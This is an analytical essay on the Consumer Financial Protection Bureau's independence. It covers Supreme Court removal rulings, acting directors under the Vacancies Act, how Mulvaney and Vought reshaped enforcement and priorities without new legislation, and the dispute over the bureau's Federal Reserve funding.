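Brett Kavanaugh's objection to the director's protection reached the Supreme Court through Seila Law, a small California law firm that offered debt-relief services. The bureau demanded documents from the firm in 2017. Seila Law refused, arguing that the demand was invalid because the president could not freely dismiss the bureau's director. By the time the Court heard the case in March 2020, the Justice Department agreed with the firm about the director's protection, and so did Kraninger, whose own job security was at stake, so the Court appointed a private lawyer, Paul Clement, to defend the protection.

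On 29 June 2020 the Court struck down the protection by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the people who exercise it on his behalf. The Court had allowed two exceptions. *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), a decision about the Federal Trade Commission, let Congress protect the members of some expert boards, and *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) covered lower-ranking officers with limited duties. The bureau's director fitted neither exception, because one person could write binding rules for a large part of the economy and take firms to court. Roberts added that the five-year term meant some presidents might never appoint a director, and that the bureau's separate funding removed another means of presidential influence.

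Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, answered that the Constitution does not mention a power to remove officials and that Congress had long decided such questions case by case. She also argued, contrary to the majority, that a president can supervise one director more easily than a committee whose members can outvote or blame one another.

Seila Law asked the Court to strike down the bureau's powers along with the director's job protection, but seven justices declined. Dodd-Frank contains a severability clause, a standard provision under which the rest of a law stands if a court strikes down part of it. Roberts saw nothing to suggest that Congress would have preferred no bureau to one whose director the president could dismiss, and the four dissenters agreed. The clause arguably did more for the bureau's survival than the job protection had done in nine years. Only Clarence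 Thomas and Neil Gorsuch would have refused to enforce the demand for documents and left the director's terms of employment alone.

### A protection for whoever holds the post

The bureau's supporters opposed the ruling but were the first to benefit from it. Without it, Kraninger could have served until December 2023, and possibly longer, because the 2010 law lets a director stay on until a successor arrives. A Trump appointee would then have run the bureau for nearly three of President Biden's four years. Instead, Biden asked her to resign on the day he took office, and she did.

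The same ruling allowed Trump to dismiss Biden's appointee, Rohit Chopra, on 1 February 2025, although Chopra's term ran until the autumn of 2026.

These three changes of president give a rough measure of how long the protection delayed a new president's control of the bureau. In 2017, with the protection in force, Trump waited 308 days to put his own person in charge. Without it, Biden removed the inherited director within a day in 2021, and Trump did so within 12 days in 2025. Kavanaugh and Rachel Barkow were therefore right that removal rules matter, but each president still gained control, as Terry Moe would have expected.

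A longer delay might have mattered a great deal in 2025. If the Court had upheld the protection and Kraninger had served out her term, Biden could have appointed a director in early 2024 with a right to stay until early 2029, covering Trump's whole second term. In exchange, the bureau's supporters would have had to accept three more years of Kraninger. They would also have needed courts to keep the director in office during a lawsuit, and officials at other agencies found in 2025 that they could not count on that.

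### Boards after Trump v. Slaughter

Republican senators had demanded a bipartisan board for the bureau, similar to the Federal Trade Commission, which typically has five members, three from the president's party and two from the other. The *Humphrey's* decision had protected FTC commissioners from being fired over policy for ninety years. Trump fired both Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. A trial judge ruled for Slaughter in July, but in September the Supreme Court let her removal stand while it considered the case, according to the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. Kagan wrote in dissent that the president could now end such agencies' "bipartisanship and independence".

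The Court heard *Trump v. Slaughter* in December 2025 and decided it on 29 June 2026, six years after *Seila Law*. It overruled *Humphrey's* by six votes to three. Roberts again wrote the opinion, which the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) sets out in detail. He reasoned that the commission exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against firms or sues them in federal court, so the president must be able to dismiss its members at will. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, accused the majority of unsettling more than a century of practice and predicted "chaos" over the questions it had left open.

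The ruling itself covers only the Federal Trade Commission. But dozens of boards have similar protections, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that the president can now probably fire their members at will. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported that Trump had already fired Democratic members of other agencies, including those that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

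Barkow had expected a board to delay a hostile president by a year or two, but a president who can dismiss members on the first day does not have to wait for their terms to expire. A board would therefore not have protected the bureau from the events of 2025 for long, although its members might still have argued in public before they were dismissed.

The Court made one exception on the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, upholding job protection for Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". Trump had tried to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook, alleging that she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements, according to Paul Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*. Because of this exception, Russell Vought's claim to senators that no independent agencies exist is too broad. But the exception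 does not help the bureau, whose director is not a Federal Reserve governor.

Congress can still slow a president down. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum, so that a board cannot act with too few members, or a supermajority vote, so that it cannot act without someone from the minority party. These rules would stop a president's allies from using a board's powers freely, but they would not make the board do its work. A president who wants an agency to do nothing may welcome a quorum rule. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum when Trump fired a member in January 2025, and it could not decide cases for most of that year.

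Roberts did not say in the decision whether a president may directly dismiss "inferior officers", who report to an agency's head. The Congressional Research Service notes that the decision's reasoning could affect civil service protections too.

The ruling's reach depends on what an agency does. The Court treated carrying out a congressional mandate against private parties as executive power, but declined to define the limits of that power. A US body that only tested AI systems with the developers' consent and published its findings might not be exercising that power, so Congress might still be able to protect its members from dismissal. If Congress let the body fine companies or block a product, the protection would almost certainly fail.

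### How 210 days became 540

After dismissing Chopra, Trump used the Vacancies Act to name an acting director, as he had in 2017. He first chose his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and then Vought, who also held Mulvaney's old post as head of the budget office. He made both appointments even though lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies when a president fires the previous officeholder, since its text mentions death and resignation but not dismissal.

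The Act's main safeguard is a limit of, normally, 210 days on an acting official's service, so that a president cannot avoid the Senate indefinitely. But the limit does not apply while a first or second nomination is before the Senate. If the Senate rejects or returns the nomination, or the president withdraws it, a new 210-day period begins. The law blog Consumer Finance Monitor traced how these rules applied to Vought.

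| Date | Event | Effect on the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Trump nominates Jonathan McKernan | Vought may serve while the nomination is pending |
| 12 May 2025 | Trump withdraws McKernan | 210 more days, to early December |
| November 2025 | Trump nominates Stuart Levenbach | Vought may serve while the nomination is pending |
| 3 January 2026 | The Senate returns Levenbach's nomination without a vote | 210 more days, to 1 August |
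| 10 June 2026 | Trump nominates Brian Johnson | None, because a third nomination brings no extension |
| 1 August 2026 | Vought's time runs out | The deputy director takes over |

McKernan looks like a genuine candidate whom the administration later found more useful elsewhere. The Senate Banking Committee approved him 13 to 11 on 6 March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nominee for CFPB Director Advances to Senate Floor* (2025). He was waiting for a full Senate vote when he moved to the Treasury.

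Levenbach is harder to see that way. He worked under Vought at the budget office, where he handled natural resources, energy and water, and he had no background in consumer protection. Warren and other critics argued that his nomination served to keep Vought in place past the limit, HousingWire reported. A bureau spokesperson acknowledged that the nomination was a manoeuvre to extend Vought's tenure, according to National Mortgage News.

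Trump had made a similar nomination in June 2018, days before Mulvaney's 210 days expired. He chose Kraninger, another budget office official with little experience of consumer finance, and Mulvaney stayed for almost six more months. The Senate confirmed Kraninger, but it did not act on Levenbach's nomination, and returning it gave Vought seven more months. A rule meant to protect the Senate's role thus let the president keep an acting director longer by nominating someone nobody expected the Senate to confirm.

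Vought reached the limit after 540 days and gave up the title, but he may have kept most of his influence. Mark Paoletta, the deputy director and chief legal officer, became acting director. Paoletta had been a principal architect of the bureau's legal strategy under Vought, and Consumer Finance Monitor expected no change of policy. It also cited a report by the news site Semafor that Vought would stay as a senior adviser until the Senate confirmed a director. Vought kept his job at the White House throughout.

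The Vacancies Act's time limit applies to the vacancy, not to each person who fills it, so Paoletta's authority apparently rests on the Dodd-Frank clause that English had relied on unsuccessfully. That clause says the deputy shall serve when the director is unavailable, and it sets no time limit. In January 2026 the deputy was Geoffrey Gradler, and Consumer Finance Monitor expected him to take over in August, but by then Paoletta was deputy. Since the director appoints the deputy, an acting director can in effect choose who comes next. Cordray tried to choose his successor this way in 2017, but the president wanted somebody else. The approach worked in 2026 because the president did not object.

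### Brian Johnson's nomination

The 210-day limit may have had one real effect. With Vought's time running out and no further extension available, Trump nominated Brian Johnson, who had relevant experience. Johnson worked at the bureau from December 2017 to March 2020, mostly as acting deputy director and then deputy director, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Director Nominee Brian Johnson Won't Endorse Eliminating the CFPB* (2026). He had earlier spent more than five years as a lawyer for the House committee that oversees the bureau, and since November 2024 he had been a compliance officer at Capital One, a large credit card lender. *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (Sweet, 2026) describes him as a powerful aide to Kraninger with wide freedom to decide what the bureau worked on.

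The administration had another reason to want a confirmed director. Berry (2026) reported in *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed* that a judge approved an agreement in July 2026 putting mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirmed one. Johnson told senators that month that he would keep an "open mind" about staffing, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB nominee Johnson pledges to restore accountability at agency* (2026). Reuters reported that Democrats on the committee objected that he was too close to the industry. All of them voted against him in the 13 to 11 committee vote in September.

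Johnson was still waiting for a vote of the full Senate on 3 December, when senators voted 51 to 36 to limit debate on a resolution to consider a group of nominations together, according to Yeas & Nays' *An executive resolution authorizing the en bloc consideration in Executive Session* (2026). It is unclear whether the group includes him. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, his nomination will lapse and Paoletta can apparently remain in charge. If the Senate confirms him, he will have a five-year term, but the president who takes office in January 2029 can dismiss him on the first day.

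## How much could a new head change without new law?

Mick Mulvaney ran the bureau from 27 November 2017 until Kathleen Kraninger took over on 11 December 2018. Congress did not change the bureau's structure or powers during that year, so Mulvaney had only the authority that Dodd-Frank already gave a director. That was enough for nearly everything he wanted to do, and he seldom had to give reasons.

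### The freeze of November 2017

On his first day Mulvaney imposed a 30-day freeze on hiring, new rules and payments from the civil penalty fund, which uses fines to compensate victims whose own lender cannot pay them. He told reporters that his new powers "would frighten most of you" (Fox News, *Mulvaney announces hiring, regulation freezes at CFPB*). Within a week he had reportedly also paused new enforcement actions while he reviewed the existing ones (InfoBytes, *Mulvaney Completes First Week as Acting Director of CFPB*, 2017). Leandra English, who was still claiming his job in court, emailed staff on 30 November urging them to carry on with their cases (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Democratic senators oppose Mulvaney freeze on payments from CFPB civil penalty fund*, 2017).

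Mulvaney lifted part of the freeze early, approving payments from the penalty fund by 6 December, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Mulvaney puts hold on CFPB data collection* (2017). But he had also stopped the bureau from collecting data that identified individuals, such as records of single loans, until it improved its data security. He had a defensible reason, because the bureau's inspector general had reported security weaknesses earlier that year. However, examiners need loan records, so such a measure can slow their work.

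The pause in lawsuits was the easiest step to defend legally. Dodd-Frank lets the bureau sue firms but does not specify which firms or how often. Since the Supreme Court decided *Heckler v. Chaney* in 1985, judges have also presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to bring a case. Borrowers therefore generally cannot make the bureau sue a lender, although lenders can contest the suits it does bring.

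### The memo and the strategic plan

In his January 2018 email to the staff, Mulvaney also announced a review of everything the bureau did, "from investigations to lawsuits and everything in between". The National Law Review quoted him as writing that enforcement lawyers would no longer "go looking for excuses to bring lawsuits". The email had no legal force outside the agency and needed none, because its recipients worked for him.

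Federal law requires the bureau to publish a five-year strategic plan, and Mulvaney used the one due in February 2018 to make the new approach official. In the CFPB's announcement, he repeated his promise to "go no further" than the statute. The plan committed the bureau to protecting everyone's legal rights equally, including those of the firms it regulated, and to writing rules that would relieve "unwarranted regulatory burdens".

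*Reform From Within* (2018), by the law firm Hunton & Williams, compares the plan with its 2013 predecessor. The new goals closely followed the statement of purpose in Dodd-Frank, but most of the old performance targets were gone. The 2013 plan had set deadlines, listed types of complaint to tackle and named laws that the bureau would enforce more heavily. The firm thought Mulvaney dropped the targets because critics had accused the bureau of exceeding its mandate. Without them, outsiders could no longer use the bureau's own plan to show that it was falling short.

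Even under "go no further", the director had to decide how far the law went. Early in 2018 Mulvaney dropped a lawsuit against four payday lenders that the bureau had accused of charging between 440 and 950 percent interest. In February he told a conference of state attorneys general that two of them had opposed the case, and that he would look to the states for more leadership on enforcement. *Pushing the Envelope* (2018), a hostile report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff, gives the fullest account of this episode. It points out that the bureau's complaint covered borrowers in sixteen states, and that officials in Connecticut and New York had already told the lenders that their loans appeared to break state law.

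Mulvaney took a different approach to the Military Lending Act, which caps interest on loans to service members at 36 percent. In August 2018 news reports revealed that the bureau would stop routinely examining lenders for violations. Mulvaney justified this on legal grounds rather than as a change of priorities, arguing that Congress had never given the bureau power to conduct such examinations, although the bureau could still sue lenders under the act. The Democratic staff cited lawyers who thought the bureau's general duty to detect risks to consumers covered the examinations. A new reading of the law can be harder to reverse than a new priority, because a successor has to reject the reading before resuming the work.

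### Offices, advisers and staff

The fair lending office, which Dodd-Frank requires, deals with discrimination against borrowers. On 30 January 2018 Mulvaney told employees that he would move it into the director's own office and transfer its supervision and enforcement work to the bureau's general divisions. The office had played a leading part in cases that won more than $400 million for borrowers, including $80 million from Ally Financial over car loans and $25 million from Hudson City Savings Bank over mortgages.

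The Democratic staff argued that the change broke the law. The statute required the office to exist, but gave it "such powers and duties as the Director may delegate", followed by a list that includes oversight and enforcement of fair lending laws. The staff read the list as compulsory and cited the report of the House and Senate negotiators, who had written that the office "will oversee the enforcement" of those laws. Congress probably expected the office to do so. But Mulvaney could easily answer that "may delegate" left the choice to him, and no court ruled against him.

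Eric Blankenstein, a political appointee, oversaw the office after the change. In September 2018 a newspaper reported on his old blog, which the Democratic staff described as racist and sexist. The office's director expressed strong misgivings about him, and the staff union filed a mass grievance.

The bureau's work on student lending had less legal protection. The statute requires a student loan ombudsman, who handles borrowers' complaints about private loans, but it does not mention the Office for Students and Young Consumers, which supported the ombudsman. In May 2018 Mulvaney merged that office into the financial education office. Seth Frotman, the ombudsman, resigned in late August, writing that the bureau had "abandoned the very consumers it is tasked by Congress with protecting".

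The law also requires a Consumer Advisory Board, but the director chooses its members. *Playing Politics with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (Mogilnicki and Bartholomew, 2026) reports that Mulvaney cancelled the board's meetings several times and dismissed all 25 members in June 2018.

Mulvaney could not easily dismiss the career managers who ran the bureau's divisions, so he gave each of them a political partner. Mogilnicki and Bartholomew, two lawyers at Covington & Burling, describe these "policy assistant directors" as a way to make sure staff followed his lead. He hired them under Schedule C, a category of federal job outside the merit-based civil service, which meant he could dismiss them at will. The Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff counted twelve such appointees by November 2018, whereas the director had previously been the only political appointee. A month later,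 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2018) put the number at more than a dozen and asked Kraninger to remove them.

The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute found this complaint ironic. It argued in *Senate Democrats' Report Misses Mark on Mulvaney* that a Democratic administration had set up the bureau and hired about 1,600 people, most of whom leaned left, so a dozen Republicans seemed modest by comparison. That may be a fair point about balance, but it leaves out that the appointees worked alongside the managers of every division.

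The bureau scaled back Cordray's program under Mulvaney but kept most of the people who had carried it out. Between November 2017 and May 2018, its workforce shrank from 1,633 to 1,594, or 2.4 percent, while the director's office grew from 34 to 39. The division that examined and sued firms lost 27 of its 751 employees.

Mulvaney had little trouble with his mandatory duties, because he could do the minimum they required. Twice a year the director must report to Congress on the problems consumers face. Cordray's last report covered these problems in 27 pages, while Mulvaney's first covered them in two, plus three on complaints. Mulvaney also noticed that the law required him to "appear" before congressional committees but did not expressly require him to answer questions, though he did answer them. In April 2018 he told bankers that he saw nothing in Dodd-Frank requiring him to publish complaints,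 but the bureau continued to publish them.

### The payday lending rule

Rules were much harder to change than priorities. On 5 October 2017, seven weeks before Cordray left, the bureau finished a rule on payday loans after five years of work. The main part required lenders to check that a customer could afford to repay a loan before making it. Another part limited how often lenders could try to withdraw money from a customer's bank account after a failed attempt. Lenders had until August 2019 to comply with most of the rule.

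Mulvaney announced in January 2018 that the bureau would reconsider the payday rule, and he also looked for ways to stop it faster than notice-and-comment rulemaking would allow. He urged members of Congress to cancel it by resolution, but Congress did not act. According to the Democratic staff, no agency head had ever before publicly asked Congress to cancel one of their own agency's rules.

In April 2018 two trade groups for payday lenders sued the bureau to overturn the rule. The next month the bureau joined them in asking the judge to postpone the compliance deadline, arguing that there might be "no rule at all" once it finished its review. This came close to the "friendly litigation" that David Noll listed among the methods of administrative sabotage. The judge refused in June but suspended the deadline in November.

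Kraninger then followed the normal procedure, proposing to repeal the affordability requirement in February 2019 and completing the repeal in July 2020. She kept the limits on bank withdrawals. The repeal came thirty months after Mulvaney's announcement, which suggests that rulemaking procedure restrains a hostile head fairly well. It did much less for borrowers, because the suspension and further delays meant that lenders never had to check affordability. If the rule had taken effect a year before Cordray left, lenders would have had to follow it while Mulvaney tried to repeal it.

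The Competitive Enterprise Institute defended the review, arguing that the rule's main provisions lacked enough evidence. Even if that is right, it does not explain why Mulvaney tried to stop the rule before he had finished reviewing the evidence.

### How far enforcement fell

The best-known count of the bureau's enforcement is the Consumer Federation of America's *Dormant* (2019), by Christopher Peterson, a law professor who was then the federation's director of financial services. He classified every enforcement action the bureau had announced from its opening until three months into Kraninger's term. He found that activity had fallen by 80 percent from its 2015 peak, and that average relief to victims per case had fallen by 96 percent.

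According to the federation's summary, *CFPB Law Enforcement Plummets Under Trump Administration* (2019), the bureau announced 15 student lending cases and 11 cases under the law against credit discrimination while Cordray led it. It had announced none of either type since he left.

Peterson's finding about the number of cases holds up, even though his employer campaigns for stronger consumer protection and he chose the busiest year as his starting point. The Senate's Democratic staff counted ten enforcement actions in Mulvaney's year and more than forty in the year before, a fall of at least three-quarters. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which had reason to dispute those figures, accepted the ten and conceded a "drop off", but replied that Cordray's bureau had brought only six actions in his first year. That comparison is weak because Cordray was starting from nothing, while Mulvaney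 took over a full staff and a large stock of open investigations.

Peterson calculated that the bureau returned about $43 million a week to consumers under Cordray, $6.4 million under Mulvaney and $925,000 in Kraninger's first three months, according to the executive summary that Public Citizen reproduced. The weekly total fell by 85 percent between Cordray and Mulvaney. If the number of cases fell by about three-quarters, relief per case fell by roughly 40 percent, far less than the 96 percent figure. The larger figure probably reflects Peterson's choice of 2015 for comparison, or the very small sums returned in Kraninger's first months.

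Almost all of Mulvaney's total comes from one case. At $6.4 million a week, the total for his year was about $350 million, and Citibank alone agreed in June 2018 to return $335 million to credit card customers. Without that settlement, the fall would look even steeper than Peterson's headline figure.

*Consumer Carnage*, Zibel's report for Public Citizen, found a milder decline. Completed cases with fines of at least $5,000 at the bureau and two other consumer agencies fell 37 percent, from 133 in Obama's last two years to 84 in Trump's first two. Cordray still ran the bureau for the first ten months of Trump's term, so these figures are weaker evidence about Mulvaney.

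Peterson's measure of relief also leaves out penalties, and the largest action of Mulvaney's year was a penalty. In April 2018 the bureau fined Wells Fargo $1 billion for charging car buyers for insurance they did not need and mortgage customers for delays the bank had caused. Half of the fine went to another bank regulator, which had joined the case. Mulvaney was reportedly instrumental in securing the fine, according to Mogilnicki and Bartholomew. Months earlier, President Trump had tweeted that penalties against the bank would not be dropped and might be "substantially increased". The Democratic staff took the tweet as evidence that the White House was directing the bureau. If they were right, political control of the bureau could lead to a large penalty as well as prevent one.

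Older lawsuits continued too. The bureau had sued Navient, a large student loan company, two days before Trump's inauguration, and it kept the case going under Mulvaney and Kraninger. Navient settled in 2024 and agreed to pay borrowers $100 million.

Kraninger's record shows how quickly an agency can bring its case numbers back up if it still has its staff. Cowie (2021), who coded more than two hundred details of each public action for *Is the CFPB Still on the Beat?*, found that her bureau filed 51 cases in 660 days, about 28 a year, and that by the summer of 2020 it was filing six a month. Mogilnicki and Bartholomew consider her record comparable to Cordray's in volume.

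Cowie was less impressed, because the cases had become smaller. Banks accounted for fewer than 8 percent of Kraninger's cases, compared with almost 22 percent of Cordray's. In eight of the cases filed that summer, the bureau accused mortgage lenders of misleading advertising, often aimed at veterans, and none of the eight returned money to borrowers. In 2014 the bureau had made the lender Amerisave pay consumers $14.9 million for similar conduct. Cowie's figures stop in September 2020, and he warns that a count cannot measure the quality of a case. Still, the figures show why a regulator's recovery is hard to judge from the number of lawsuits alone.

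### Did consumers get less money back?

Haendler and Heimer (2021), in *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*, tried to measure how the change of government affected people who complained to the bureau. A company may answer a complaint by explaining itself, correcting a mistake or paying the customer. About 5 percent of the complaints they studied, which were filed between January 2014 and March 2020, ended with a payment. They compared complaints from before and after Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2017, using census data to estimate the income and racial makeup of the area each complaint came from.

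After the inauguration, a complaint was about 30 percent less likely to end in a payment, and poorer and Black areas lost most.

| Areas complaints came from | Ended in a payment under Obama | Ended in a payment under Trump |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the highest incomes | 6.9% | 5.78% |
| Fifth with the lowest incomes | 5.47% | 3.48% |
| Fifth with the smallest Black share of residents | 6.41% | 5.54% |
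| Fifth with the largest Black share of residents | 5.77% | 3.04% |

Haendler and Heimer found no downward trend before the inauguration and a sharp fall of about two percentage points starting in the quarter after it, when Cordray was still in charge and would be for months. They concluded that companies expected a friendlier regulator and became less generous in advance. If so, firms doubted that Cordray's policies would last, even though for-cause protection kept him in his job.

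Other changes in early 2017 might account for part of the fall, because the study has no comparison group of complaints that the election could not have affected. For example, the bureau revised its complaint categories that April. Haendler and Heimer matched the old categories to the new ones, but the mix of complaints may still have shifted. The gap between rich and poor areas had already begun to widen during the 2016 campaign, and its further widening under Trump was no longer statistically significant when they compared complaints about the same company. Their public data did not show how much anyone received.

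Haendler and Heimer later obtained confidential data from the bureau on nearly two million complaints. Their 2025 paper, *The Hidden Costs of Financial Services*, reports that a successful complaint brought an average of $1,470 and that total payments had grown substantially over time. In 2021 they had found little difference between the complaints that richer and poorer people wrote, but with the fuller records they found that people with more income and education were more likely to ask for a refund, allege fraud and attach documents. When the bureau checked how companies had responded, payments rose, but mostly for those same people. The paper discloses that Heimer had been an unpaid contract employee of the bureau.

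The 2025 findings support the idea that scrutiny by the bureau gets consumers more money, but they weaken the case that a change of president caused the gap between rich and poor. Neither study isolates Mulvaney's effect, because payments began falling before he arrived.

### What later heads kept and reversed

In her first weeks, Kraninger abandoned Mulvaney's most mocked project, his attempt to rename the agency the Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection (Mont 2018). Mogilnicki and Bartholomew praise her for seeking compromises with Cordray's legacy. Democrats disagreed. *Consumers Under Attack* (2020), another report by the Senate Banking Committee's minority staff, has a chapter entitled "Sabotaging the CFPB".

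The larger reversals began in January 2021, when President Biden made Dave Uejio, a longtime bureau employee, acting director. Uejio used the same powers as Mulvaney for opposite purposes. Rohit Chopra took over that October and went further than Cordray had. In December 2022 his bureau ordered Wells Fargo to pay $3.7 billion, including more than $2 billion for customers. Chopra also brought back Seth Frotman, the ombudsman who had resigned in protest, as the bureau's general counsel.

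| Change under Mulvaney or Kraninger | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Examinations under the Military Lending Act stopped, 2018 | Uejio resumed them in June 2021 |
| Consumer Advisory Board dismissed, 2018 | Kraninger gave advisory committees a larger role in 2019; Uejio added thirteen board members in 2021 |
| New policy limiting the term "abusive", January 2020 | Uejio withdrew it in March 2021; Chopra issued a broader one in April 2023 |
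| Affordability checks for payday loans repealed, July 2020 | Still repealed in December 2026 |

Later directors could undo most of these changes with a memo or a notice because Mulvaney and Kraninger had made them that way. The payday repeal lasted because it was a full regulation, and reversing it required the same procedure that had slowed Mulvaney down. To restore the affordability checks, Chopra would have had to write a new rule, justify it with evidence and defend it against the same lenders in court, and he never proposed one.

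Some losses were permanent for other reasons. The bureau generally has three years to sue after it discovers a violation, so a new director cannot revive every investigation that an earlier one dropped. Borrowers who took out unaffordable payday loans after August 2019 will not get the protection the rule would have given them.

The repeated reversals also made the law less predictable. Dodd-Frank bans "abusive" practices, a term new to federal consumer law. Cordray applied it cautiously, and Kraninger held a symposium with a wide range of interested groups before issuing her policy. Uejio withdrew that policy without explaining in detail his reasons or how firms should now interpret the term. House Republicans objected that an acting director should not make such changes, much as Democrats had objected to Mulvaney. Mogilnicki and Bartholomew argue that the swings grew wider with each change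 of leadership, and that the bureau itself may be harmed most, because firms and consumers cannot rely on what it tells them.

Chopra's reversals did not last either. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including his policy on abusive practices. By the end of that year, Russell Vought had told Congress in the *Semi-Annual Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* that the bureau was working to reverse the "abuses and overreach" of its previous leadership.

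## Did independent funding protect the bureau?

Mulvaney and Vought each stopped the flow of money to the bureau without a vote in Congress. They could do this because the 2010 law relies on the bureau's own director to ask for the money.

Section 5497 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, *Funding; penalties and fines*, sets the bureau's funding formula. Each year or quarter, the director decides how much is "reasonably necessary" for the bureau's work, taking into account money it already has. The Federal Reserve's board of governors must transfer that amount from the system's "combined earnings", up to a yearly cap. A director who needs more can report the shortfall to Congress, which may then grant an appropriation. The appropriations committees cannot review the transfers, and the director does not need the consent of the White House budget office. Mulvaney and Vought each also ran that office,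 so not needing its consent gave the bureau little protection under them.

The formula does not expressly require the director to contact the Federal Reserve. In practice, directors sent it a letter every quarter, and it always paid.

### The cap and the 2025 cut

From fiscal year 2013 the cap was based on 12 percent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses. Those expenses were about $4.98 billion, so the first cap at that rate was $598 million. The cap rises each year with an index of pay for state and local government workers, according to PolicyRisk's *Funding; Penalties and Fines*, a summary of the section. The Federal Reserve's later spending does not affect it. By fiscal 2025 the cap had reached $823 million.

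In July 2025 Congress lowered the rate from 12 percent to 6.5 percent and kept the yearly adjustment.

| Share of 2009 expenses | Before adjustment | At fiscal 2025 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 12 percent (old cap) | $598 million | $823 million |
| 6.5 percent (new cap) | $324 million | $446 million |

The change cut the maximum a director could request by 46 percent. This mattered little to Vought, who wanted a far smaller agency, but it will limit any successor who wants to rebuild the bureau.

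### Two requests for nothing

On 17 January 2018 Mulvaney wrote to Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, and requested zero dollars for the quarter. The bureau expected to spend $145 million and had $177 million in reserve, which Cordray had kept for emergencies. Mulvaney saw no need for a reserve, since the Federal Reserve had never turned down a request. He also pointed out that leaving the money with the Federal Reserve would help reduce the federal deficit.

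Mulvaney requested zero dollars, ran the bureau on its reserve, and asked for money again in the spring. David Noll considered the zero request sabotage, but it was fairly ordinary legally, because a director must take into account the money the bureau already has, and Mulvaney had enough. Still, the request showed that a director could halt the transfers with a single letter.

Vought sent a similar letter on 8 February 2025, the day after he took over. This time the reserve was about $712 million, which he called excessive, and it lasted for most of the year. It allowed Vought to go without new money while he tried to close the bureau, but it also gave the staff union time to win an injunction before the money ran low.

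### The Supreme Court upholds the funding

Meanwhile, the two payday lending groups that sued in April 2018 attacked the formula itself, arguing that Congress had unconstitutionally given up its control over public money. A federal appeals court in New Orleans agreed in October 2022 and struck down the payday rule's surviving limits on bank withdrawals. The court's reasoning threatened every other rule the bureau had written, because the same money had paid for all of them.

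The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two on 16 May 2024, in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America*. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under "Appropriations made by Law". Clarence Thomas, who in *Seila Law* had taken a harder line against the bureau than most of his colleagues, wrote the majority opinion. He studied how English, colonial and early American legislatures had used the word "appropriation", and concluded that a law qualifies if it identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which officials may spend it, as Dodd-Frank does. He found no requirement that Congress vote every year or fix an exact sum, and noted that the first Congresses had let the customs service and the post office fund themselves from the money they collected.

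In a concurrence that Brett Kavanaugh and two other justices joined, Elena Kagan added that Congress had kept using such flexible arrangements ever since.

Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Neil Gorsuch. He thought the majority's test left the constitutional rule with almost no force, since Congress could satisfy it by giving an agency money forever and letting the agency choose the amount. Older self-funded agencies relied mostly on fees from the people who used their services, which kept them in check. The bureau gets its money from another agency that raises its own, and it may keep what it does not spend. Alito could find no earlier agency with that combination.

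The majority argued more persuasively about what the Constitution requires, but Alito was right that the arrangement weakened Congress's control over the bureau, as it was meant to. Neither opinion considered a director who did not want the money. The withdrawal limits that the Court had preserved took effect in March 2025, just as the bureau announced that it would not prioritize enforcing them.

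### Profit or revenue?

Thomas's test, under which an appropriation must identify a source of funds, also led the bureau's opponents to ask what happens when that source is empty. Five days after the decision, Hal Scott, an emeritus professor at Harvard Law School, argued in the Wall Street Journal that the bureau's victory was hollow because the Federal Reserve had no earnings to give it.

The Federal Reserve earns interest on the bonds it holds and pays interest to banks on the deposits they keep with it. It made a profit every year from 1915 to 2021. Then it raised interest rates to fight inflation, and its payments to banks soon exceeded its income, but it kept funding the bureau.

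Several companies that the bureau was suing took up Scott's argument and asked judges to dismiss their cases. The bureau replied that "combined earnings" meant revenue, as did the state of Texas, which was bringing its own case under Dodd-Frank. Two judges held that unlawful funding would not require them to dismiss a case, and a third rejected the motion in one sentence, so no judge had yet ruled on what the phrase meant.

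Under Vought the bureau reversed its position. He referred the question to the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department whose opinions bind the executive branch. Its opinion of 7 November 2025, *Whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau May Continue to Draw Funds* (2025), concluded that "combined earnings" means profits, calculated as revenue minus interest expenses.

The definition of "earnings" determines whether the bureau can get funding in a year when the Federal Reserve loses money. In 2024 the Federal Reserve took in roughly $159 billion in interest and paid out about $227 billion. If "earnings" means revenue, the interest income was more than enough to fund an agency costing less than $1 billion, but if it means profit, there were no earnings to draw on because the Federal Reserve lost about $68 billion.

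The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion is also the most thorough published case against the judges who later rejected the profit reading. Its main arguments concern the words Congress chose:

- Dictionaries, and especially accounting dictionaries, define "earnings" as what remains of revenue after costs.
- Congress wrote "revenues" in other parts of Dodd-Frank, so it presumably meant something different by "earnings".
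- Another statute has the Federal Reserve pay dividends from its "net earnings", meaning what is left after operating expenses. Plain "earnings" should therefore be a larger sum than net earnings but a smaller one than revenue. Revenue minus interest fits that description, because interest is a bank's equivalent of the cost of the goods a shop sells.
- The House's version of the bill would have paid the bureau without naming a source. Congress instead adopted the Senate's text, which named one.

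The lawyers added that the choice would have seemed sensible in 2010. The Federal Reserve had made more than $57 billion the year before and had not lost money in any year in living memory, so legislators could regard its profits as a safe source of funding.

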